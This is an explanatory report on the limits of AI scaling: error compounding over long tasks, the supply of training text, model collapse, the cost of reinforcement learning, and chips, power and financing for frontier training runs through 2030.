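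With *s* at one half, a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% it can complete about 693, and at 99.99% about 6,900. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a chart of test scores, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

Neither assumption holds for real models. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total of the numbers. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of these, with 32 billion weights, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, but they still made more mistakes when the conversation already contained mistakes. Reasoning before answering fixed this problem. It also let models complete more steps in a single turn. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four,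 while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

Under the compounding argument, scaling still takes a lot of compute. If the length of task rises in step with the inverse of the error rate, doubling the length means halving the error, which takes 90 times the compute under the 2022 law. With compute growing fivefold a year, the time horizon would double every 2.8 years. METR measured a doubling every seven months up to 2025, and more recent estimates are faster still. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something the formula leaves out, such as reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better methods. Pessimists who rely on the formula overestimate the compute developers have needed for each doubling, but the formula also gives optimists no reason to expect the doublings to continue.

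Better models sometimes bring no extra benefit because of the people using them. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic tasks, with help from one of 13 models or from none. With a tenfold rise in training compute, participants took 6% less time, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.31). Expert graders also marked analytical and writing tasks on a seven-point scale. When models worked alone, their scores rose by about half a point for every tenfold rise in compute, and the best averaged over 6, against 3.5 for people without AI. But people with a model's help averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used, as they improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. Participants used a plain text chat on tasks of an hour or less, so the result is weak evidence about agents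 that work by themselves.

Value can also jump at a threshold. For example, one $100,000 query that solves an open research problem could be worth far more than a thousand $100 queries that fail, according to the forum post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*.

### A wall on MMLU-Pro

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) is the clearest recent attempt to argue from scaling laws that AI progress will hit a wall. Shukla drew an S-shaped curve of MMLU-Pro scores against training compute, anchored on Meta's Llama 3 70B and Anthropic's Claude 4.1. The curve reaches 90%, Shukla's stand-in for AGI, at about 10^25 FLOP and levels off near 95%. Shukla estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points. The paper concludes that scale alone will not lead to AGI, and Shukla expects progress to come from longer reasoning, more efficient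 designs and better refinement after training.

The estimate is shaky. Many S-shaped curves pass through two points, so the shape depends heavily on the exponent. Shukla takes 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues, but that is their exponent for model size. The exponent for compute is about 0.15, well outside the range of 0.26 to 0.42 that Shukla allows for error. Shukla's figures are also inconsistent. Elsewhere Shukla puts the gain per tenfold rise in compute at about 12 points at 10^25 FLOP, 3 points at 10^26 and under 1 point beyond 10^27. Starting from 90%, gains that shrink at that rate would add about 9 more points, taking the score to 99%, above the 95% ceiling.

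However, a better curve would have flattened too, because no score can exceed 100%. If every tenfold rise in compute tripled a model's ratio of right answers to wrong ones, its score would rise from 50% to 75%, 90%, 96.4% and then 98.8%. The gains shrink from 25 points to about 2, even though the ratio triples every time. Errors in the test can lower the maximum score further. If the official answers to 5% of the questions are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%.

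Zhang and colleagues' results also complicate Shukla's advice. Refinement let small models nearly catch up with larger ones in mathematics, but they stayed far behind on tests that depend heavily on knowledge, such as MMLU-Pro. According to Bengio and colleagues, larger training runs were also still improving models in early 2026.

In the year after Shukla wrote, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and agents began to complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Much of that progress may have come by the routes Shukla recommends, so it doesn't refute the claim about scale alone. It does show that the last few points of an exam can be a poor guide to what models will do next.

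### Bounded and unbounded measures

A measure of capability can be bounded, like a percentage score, or unbounded, like the time horizon. Fogelson and colleagues use two imaginary developers to show that the choice between them can reverse the conclusion. One developer increases its training budget exponentially, while the other keeps its budget fixed and benefits only from cheaper chips and better methods that are available to everyone. On any bounded measure that rises with compute, the gap between the two eventually closes because both approach the same maximum. On an unbounded measure, the gap generally lasts forever. It closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises only from 4.1 to 4.7 when compute goes from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP.

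For illustration, they take the trend that METR measured up to 2025, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, and assume that the fixed-budget developer progresses at 55% of that speed. The figures below follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts.

| Years after GPT-4 | 50% time horizon, growing budget | 50% time horizon, fixed budget | Success on a one-hour task, growing budget | Success on a one-hour task, fixed budget |
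|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 75% | 42% |
| 6 | 123 hours | 5 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 10 | 14,300 hours | 67 hours | nearly 100% | 97% |

Both halves of the table describe the same models. After ten years, extra spending on training barely raises their success on one-hour tasks, but it makes the difference between a time horizon of less than two working weeks and one of about seven working years.

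Both measures are valid. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right, so will gradually stop noticing the difference between expensive and cheap models. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job and will keep gaining from better models. Similarly, chess programs have kept getting stronger with more compute, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a stronger program.

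A bounded score is most useful for detecting a wall when it stalls far below the maximum. If the best models stayed at 60% for several generations on a test where skilled people score 95%, the cap on scores could not explain the stall, and a generality limit would be a serious possibility. Near the maximum, the error rate is more informative than the score, since going from 98% to 99% halves the number of mistakes. The error rate is also a better guide to cost. Under the 2022 law, cutting errors tenfold through training compute alone would take about three million times as much compute. For a job that tolerates only one mistake in a thousand, that could amount to a cost limit even though the model's score looks nearly perfect.

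Nothing in the definition of an unbounded measure forces it to flatten. If the time horizon's doubling time stretched from months to years, the slowdown would be real, unless the test had run out of long tasks. Such measures do sometimes level off. Fogelson and colleagues cite findings that the time horizon rises less and less as a model gets more compute at inference, and that playing strength in some board games stops rising. Growth in an unbounded measure is weaker evidence against a wall than a slowdown is for one. A 50% time horizon can double while the model still makes too many mistakes on short tasks for a bank or a hospital to use it, and nobody may want to buy the longer jobs it can now succeed at half the time.

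Whether cost limits AI progress depends on how much money the added capability earns, so Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue from AI systems an especially important measure. Revenue has so far risen fast enough to justify the growth in compute, but they say more work is needed to understand how it scales with investment.

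## What happens when models have learned from all the human text there is?

Under the 2022 scaling law, a larger model needs more text as well as more compute, and the supply of human writing is finite. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers split it evenly between model size and text, each must grow about 2.2-fold a year (the square root of 5). Human writing grows much more slowly than that. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of 3% a year for the growth of web text. On this argument, pre-training, the first stage of training, must slow for lack of text even if chips stay plentiful.

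### How much text there is

The usual estimate of how much public human text is good enough for training is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI. The study projected that models would use all of this text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the web from the size of Google's index, which they put at 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raised their central estimate to 510 trillion. Filtering experiments suggested that only 10% to 40% of that was worth keeping. They then multiplied the remainder by up to five, because a model can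 learn from the same text more than once. For example, keeping 20% and counting it three times gives 306 trillion tokens.

Training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. At that pace, training sets would grow from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in a little over three years. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run use up text sooner, because they train a small model on much more text than the scaling law recommends. Using five times the recommended ratio of text to weights would bring the date when text runs out forward to 2027, and using a hundred times the ratio would bring it forward to 2025.

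The 2024 estimate revised one from two years earlier, when the same group counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected it to run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than collections of books and papers, and that repeating text did little harm. The estimate grew thirtyfold, almost entirely because of these findings. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* later included images, video and audio, and estimated that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens would be available by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, calls finding enough data a possible but surmountable challenge.

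Progress would continue for a while after models had learned from all the human text. With 300 trillion tokens, the data term in the 2022 formula is 410.7/(3 × 10^14)^0.28, or about 0.036, and no increase in model size can remove it. Chinchilla's reducible error was about 0.25, so that error could still fall roughly sevenfold. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that enlarging models on a fixed stock of text could improve them at most as much as another hundredfold increase in compute would with ample text. After that, the error would level off.

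### Using the same text again

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes an earlier law for repeated text, in which each extra pass is worth less than the one before. If *U* is the amount of unique text, *r* the number of extra passes and *c* a fitted constant, then

effective text = *U* × (1 + *c* × (1 − e^(−*r*/*c*)))

However many passes a model makes over its data, the effective amount of data never exceeds (1 + *c*) times the original. Under this law, extra passes may stop helping, but they never make the model worse.

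In practice they can. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 million to 361 million weights for up to 16 passes and compared them with models of the same size that saw only fresh text. A token on its second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about

passes = 2.7 × (training tokens per weight)^0.24

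That is five or six passes at 20 tokens per weight and about ten at 300. With 500 million unique tokens, the run with the lowest predicted loss used 164 million weights and 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, using more compute for either a larger model or more passes raised the predicted loss.

Larger models tolerated less repetition of the same text. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* extrapolates a similar trend and finds that the common rule of four passes suits only models of around 3 billion weights. But Chai and Xiong also found that the best number hardly changes if unique text grows along with the model, so this becomes a problem for the largest models when the text stops growing.

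Chai and Xiong used one training recipe, and Kim and colleagues show how much the recipe matters. They trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, loss eventually rose as they added passes over the text or weights to the model, because the models were fitting quirks of the training text. When they raised weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, to as much as 30 times its normal strength, loss kept falling as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered loss further. The standard recipe, which already repeated its text, would have needed an estimated 5.17 times as much text to do as well.

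Running several models together takes a lot of computing power, but Kim and colleagues trained a single model, one-eighth the size of the group, to imitate it and kept 83% of the benefit. If demand for text grows 2.2-fold a year, needing a fifth as much text postpones the shortage by about two years. It is uncertain whether this saving holds at full scale, because the experiments used 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the estimated stock.

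### Other sources of data

Villalobos and colleagues counted each image and each second of video as 30 tokens. That gave 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, which they thought too little to prevent a bottleneck. Epoch AI suggests that other media might triple the data available. Closed social platforms and messaging apps hold perhaps a quadrillion tokens each, but rival companies control them, and training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy. Paying ten million people to type for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

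None of this helps for long. When demand grows 2.2-fold a year, tripling the stock meets it for only about 16 more months. Only a source that grows along with compute could keep up with demand for long, and the obvious candidate is text written by models.

### Model collapse

Models can generate enough new text to train on. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The worry is model collapse, in which models get worse as they learn from the output of earlier models.

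*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers further trained a small language model from Meta, with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. For every block of 64 tokens in the articles, the model then wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next generation of the model learned from that dataset and wrote another, and so on. When asked to continue a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

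When each generation of models learns from text written by the last, rare things disappear first. Suppose that one document in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and that each generation learns from 1,000 documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case no later generation can learn about it. Common phrases replace what is lost, and each model's mistakes pass to the next. But when Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles in the training data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

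In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested a more realistic arrangement, since developers usually keep their old data when new data arrive. They trained sequences of small models on children's stories, and each model generated as many new stories as there were in the original set. Error rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones in the training data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old.

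The paper proves a similar result for simple linear models. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total keeps growing. With accumulation, the *i*-th generation's data make up only 1/*i* of the training data and add only 1/*i*² as much error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded however many generations follow. The experimental results were mixed, though. In models that generated pictures of faces, error still rose slowly with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

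*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It finds that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that collapse can be worse in larger models. Much of the conflict comes from differing definitions of collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. One requires error to grow without limit, while another includes any case where a model does worse than it would have done on real data alone. Accumulation can prevent the first kind of collapse without preventing the second. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends keeping the real data from every generation and keeping their share of the mixture high enough, which is similar to the advice from the earlier experiments.

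Once developers have used up human text, they can tolerate synthetic text that is slightly worse, because they have no more real text to use. But training on it has to reduce the model's error, not just avoid collapse, because a model whose error stays level has stopped improving. A new model can learn little from an older model's unfiltered output that the older model hadn't already learned, so something outside the model has to separate good output from bad. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do this, and Villalobos and colleagues found synthetic data most promising in those fields in 2024.

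### Learning from marked attempts

Reinforcement learning builds this check into training. A developer gives the model a maths problem with a known answer, the model writes, say, sixteen attempts, and a program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). Each attempt then gets an "advantage":

advantage = its score − the average score of the sixteen

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Because the model isn't imitating human text, it can discover methods that no person wrote down.

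If all sixteen attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems at the edge of the model's ability, and harder ones as it improves. They could run short of problems instead of text, a risk that Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* raises. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites guesses that laboratories spend about 20% of their compute on generating data, which would mean billions of dollars each. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that AI systems doing AI research will invent a method that learns from as few examples as a person does, but nobody has such a method yet.

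This kind of training also taught models to make good use of long chains of reasoning, so developers can put more compute to use at inference as well as in training.

### A faster rise since 2024

The best evidence that the new route worked is that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster just as a shortage of text was supposed to be approaching. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Over the 26 months to November 2026, the faster rate adds up to about 30 points instead of 13. The extra 17 points are almost as large as the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

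The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Laboratories may have put their best work into reasoning models, which would exaggerate the difference. But Epoch AI suspects in *The promise of reasoning models* that the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok-3 learned from the output of reasoning models, which would make the difference look too small.

The change in slope also doesn't show whether reinforcement learning has raised the rate of progress permanently or provided a one-time gain. It might add 8 points a year indefinitely, or it might add 25 points in total over three years, after which progress would return to 6 points a year. The line up to November 2026 would look the same in either case. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a new statistical method, adopted that month, that better estimates the index's uncertainty, but even perfect measurements of past progress wouldn't show when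 the slope will change.

There is some reason to suspect that reasoning models brought a one-time jump in capabilities. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gains of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to a new method rather than to much more training compute. A method can be discovered only once, so later gains had to come from scaling it up or improving it further.

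### What it costs to scale reinforcement learning

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argues that scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) will soon cost too much. Ord's evidence comes from OpenAI's published charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils. Letting o1 use 100 times as much compute at inference raised its score from about 20% to 80%, but using 100 times as much compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. As a rule of thumb, 10 times as much RL compute raises scores as much as letting the model reason for three times as long.

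Ord then compares this with pre-training, counting each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 as roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Matching such a step at inference takes about 1,000 times the compute, according to other estimates. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it would take a millionfold increase. Ord thinks this is because the model learns so little from each attempt. In pre-training every token provides a correction, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

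Ord argues that reinforcement learning succeeded despite its inefficiency because laboratories started out spending almost nothing on it. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total bill by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase makes the total bill 5.5 times as large. Ord judged that leading laboratories were close to that point, with perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase remaining. Further gains would then have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which costs money every time the model is used.

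In a hypothetical example, a laboratory spends $500 million on reinforcement learning and $3 billion a year on running its model. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would cost an extra $4.5 billion, once. Getting the same gain by having the model reason three times as long would cost an extra $6 billion every year, so more training is the better choice. But the next tenfold increase in training would cost an extra $45 billion, and longer reasoning then looks much cheaper. The more people use the model, the more the laboratory can spend on training before longer reasoning becomes the cheaper option.

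Ord's exchange rates are rough because they rest mainly on a handful of tests and on one company's charts, which have no numbers on one axis. Some users may also avoid the full cost of long reasoning, because developers can train cheaper models on the reasoning that expensive ones produce. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on the output of an OpenAI model, and Epoch AI estimates that Phi-4-reasoning's own reinforcement learning took less than 0.01% of the compute of its pre-training. The Epoch index also rose in a straight line through the year after Ord wrote. This is evidence against an immediate slowdown but not against Ord's argument, which allowed for one more cheap step, and the index includes gains from longer reasoning.

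Epoch AI had reached a milder conclusion in May 2025. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1, which had appeared four months earlier. At that rate of growth, reasoning training would use as much compute as the largest training runs of any kind, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch estimated was growing about fourfold a year. Progress in reasoning might then slow too, unless most of it had come from better data and methods.

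The two views differ less than they seem to. If total compute grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in about 17 months. By Ord's estimate, reinforcement learning needs a millionfold increase in compute to produce an improvement the size of one GPT generation, which would take between eight and nine years. Pre-training needed a hundredfold increase, which would take less than three. Scaling reinforcement learning alone would therefore bring much slower progress than scaling pre-training did, but progress would continue as long as compute kept growing.

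### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Ord had to read trends off a company's charts, but researchers have since measured them directly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) on such measurements. They describe a model's score on unseen maths problems by

score = *S* + (*A* − *S*) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

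where *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *S* the score at the start, *A* the ceiling, *M* the compute that brings half the possible gain, and *B* the steepness. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

In one set of runs, *B* was about 2 for their best recipe. At that value, a model gets half its possible gain with *M* compute, 90% with three times *M* and 99% with ten times *M*. For one model practising on one set of problems, this is worse than Ord's trend, because more compute eventually adds almost nothing.

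The ceiling moved, however, when Khatri and colleagues changed other things. Doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61% in one recipe. Longer answers also raised it. A larger model, with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, outperformed a model with 8 billion weights. A run that levels off may therefore have reached only the limit of its own recipe, model or answer length. All the scores came from problems much like those in training, so the curves give little information about other kinds of work.

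*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines the part of the curve before it flattens. There, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the score by the same amount, and features of the model's pre-training predicted the size of that gain. If this holds for the biggest models, the text shortage still matters, because weaker pre-training could reduce what reinforcement learning adds.

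The paper also warns that nobody can reliably locate the ceiling without a run long enough to get near it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, fits two curves to the training of Qwen3-14B, a Chinese model with 14 billion weights. One curve levels off, while the other rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in compute. The second must fail eventually, but both fit well over the observed range.

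## How long can training runs keep growing?

Pre-training and reinforcement learning both need much more compute each year to keep improving models at the present rate, and so far developers have obtained it. According to Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these two increases would raise compute about 5.2-fold a year, which is consistent with the observed growth. The trend therefore depends mainly on budgets, and if spending stayed flat, compute would grow by only about 50% a year.

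Chip production is growing more slowly than training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI can't yet tell a real slowdown from a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

The fivefold figure is less certain for recent models, because laboratories have published little about them. The largest run Epoch AI has estimated is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's cost estimates and finds that the most expensive run now costs about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, a rise of about twofold a year rather than 3.5-fold. The chart covers only some models and may omit the most expensive recent ones. But if spending has only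 been doubling each year, compute has been growing about threefold a year (2 × 1.49), and developers will reach the limits described below later than the usual figures suggest.

### Where the trend leads

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of compute for a leading training run at about $500 million in early 2026. If that cost rises 3.5-fold a year, a run will cost $6.1 billion after two years and $75 billion after four. These figures cover only the part of the chips' working life that the run uses. If chips last four years and a run takes nine months, a $75 billion run needs about $400 billion of equipment. In 2025, Epoch AI projected a lower figure, about $200 billion, for the machines that would train the leading models of 2030.

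The supply of chips also limits how long training runs can keep growing. Suppose a training run uses 1% of the compute that a year's new chips can provide. If the run's compute grows fivefold a year and the output of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share doubles every year. It reaches 64% after six years and the whole supply in under seven. In practice, the limit would come sooner, because laboratories also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and their rivals need chips too.

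Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The share was probably still under half with xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta included. Many of the remaining chips were used to run smaller developers' models or to select posts and adverts for social media feeds. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore increase their computing power faster than the chip industry grows by taking a larger share of its output, as they have been doing. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI.

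That can't continue for long. If the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. From then on they can grow only as fast as the total. For the total to quadruple every year, the world would have to multiply its annual spending on AI equipment by about 2.7 each year (4 ÷ 1.49). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, well over a tenth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

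But Epoch AI doesn't expect a wall at that point. Flat spending would still add chips to the stock for years, each generation of chips would be better than the last, and researchers could keep training new models with the compute they had.

### Chips and memory

Manufacturers make an AI chip by joining processors to stacks of very fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. In 2025 the bottlenecks were packaging and memory, not processors, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

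New chip factories usually take three to five years to build, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a manufacturer that responds to a shortage in 2027 will open its factory between 2030 and 2032. They still think chip supply is unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at the present rate before 2030, provided investment continues. One study they cite found that existing trends in chip production could support a run with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, while the present growth rate requires only 10,000 times.

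AI chip production was still rising quickly in late 2026. Between the second and third quarters, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, raised its shipments by about 65%, to roughly 800,000 chips. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the computing power it shipped doubled, to the equivalent of two million H100s, by Epoch AI's count. Chip production had probably not reached a ceiling, although one quarter from one supplier doesn't establish a trend.

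### Electricity and building time

Engineers describe large data centres by the power they draw. One gigawatt (GW) is enough for roughly a million American homes. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 GW of power by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average power generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but about half in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. Most countries could host a few very large data centres but couldn't match the American build-out without a much bigger grid.

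The largest training runs may strain even the American grid. Bengio and colleagues report projections that the largest run of 2030 will need between 4 and 16 GW, and they judge that new power stations and transmission lines will probably be enough for runs of around 10 GW. Electricity is therefore unlikely to stop training runs from growing before 2030, but it could if demand reaches the upper end of the projected range.

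Gigawatt-scale data centres take about 2.1 years to build. Epoch AI dates each stage of construction from satellite images, permits and company statements. At the sites it has tracked, the time from the start of construction to the first gigawatt ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI says xAI planned to finish its Colossus 2 site in Memphis in 12 months. Building time delays growth but doesn't cap it, because companies can work on many sites at once. Because of the delay, much of the compute available in 2028 depends on decisions that companies made in 2026, before they knew how much they would be earning.

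According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Colossus 2 now holds the record, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, but keeping up that pace would require about 6 million by then. Unless a larger site opens first, growth at single sites will slow. Developers can avoid this limit by spreading a run over several data centres, and Epoch AI's 2025 projections assumed that they increasingly would.

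### How long a run can usefully last

Developers have also increased training compute by making runs longer. The duration of leading runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are a mistake.

The reason is that chips and methods keep improving. Suppose a laboratory wants a finished model by a certain date. An early start gives it more months of training, but with older chips and older methods. On Epoch AI's estimates, better methods make training 3 times as efficient each year and better hardware makes it 1.35 times as efficient, so together they make it 4.05 times as efficient. For a run that lasts *L* years, the useful amount of training is then proportional to

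*L* × 4.05^(−*L*)

This is greatest when *L* = 1/ln(4.05) = 0.71 years (8.6 months), or between 6 and 14 months allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. A twelve-month run still achieves 94% of the best result, but a two-year run achieves less than half.

On current trends, training runs will reach the nine-month limit in about May 2027, though the date could fall anywhere between August 2025 and September 2029. If developers then changed nothing else, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4) instead of fivefold. They could make up the difference by using more chips at once, which would further strain chip and electricity supplies. They can also ease the limit by adding new chips during a run.

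### What laboratories spend and earn

None of these physical limits looks likely to stop growth before about 2030. All of them assume, however, that somebody goes on paying.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and other infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. OpenAI projects that this will rise to $121 billion in 2028, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

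Revenue has grown just as remarkably. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The total is slightly inflated because, when customers reach its models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts everything they pay, while OpenAI counts only its own cut. You and Bye also see hints of a slowdown within the year, as combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months and then took about four months to double again.

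Anthropic's income and costs were closely matched in the third quarter. Revenue was $16.95 billion, which MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) calculates as about twelve times the figure a year earlier. But Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that growth slowed from the previous quarter and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) attributes the change to compute that the company rented on short contracts. A company that pays extra for chips at short notice usually has more customers than it can serve, so this loss is weak evidence that demand is running out. OpenAI's position looks worse. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI's loss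 grew faster than its revenue in the second quarter, and that it cut some prices after business customers moved work to cheaper Chinese models.

The larger risk is how much Anthropic has promised to spend. Rijo reports that it has committed $895.4 billion to future compute, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. That burden is manageable if revenue triples again within a year or two. But if revenue grows by 50% a year, which would be excellent for almost any other company, the commitments equal all of Anthropic's revenue for roughly the next four and a half years.

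### Who finances the gap

Most of the money for data centres has come from five companies with large, profitable businesses outside AI: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Their capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) has been growing about 70% a year, while the cash their businesses generate has been growing about 23% a year. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that this spending would overtake the cash generated around the third quarter of the year. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft was not projected to reach it until 2028.

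All five companies remained profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. But a company that spends more cash than it takes in must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). The Decoder reported that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and that Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds.

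Laboratories have found lenders too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one case. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was under $9 billion, it announced plans to put $50 billion into American computing infrastructure. It didn't need to have the money upfront, because investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a new company that buys TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the sale of the chips, and Broadcom has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion in a similar way to build five data centres, and Google promised support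 if the tenant fails to pay its rent.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The case supports that conclusion for the next year or two, since investors lent these sums against revenue Anthropic had not yet earned. It is weaker evidence that finance would hold up in a downturn. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic would find it harder to pay, used chips would sell for less, and Broadcom and Google would earn less from AI just as the lenders called on their guarantees.

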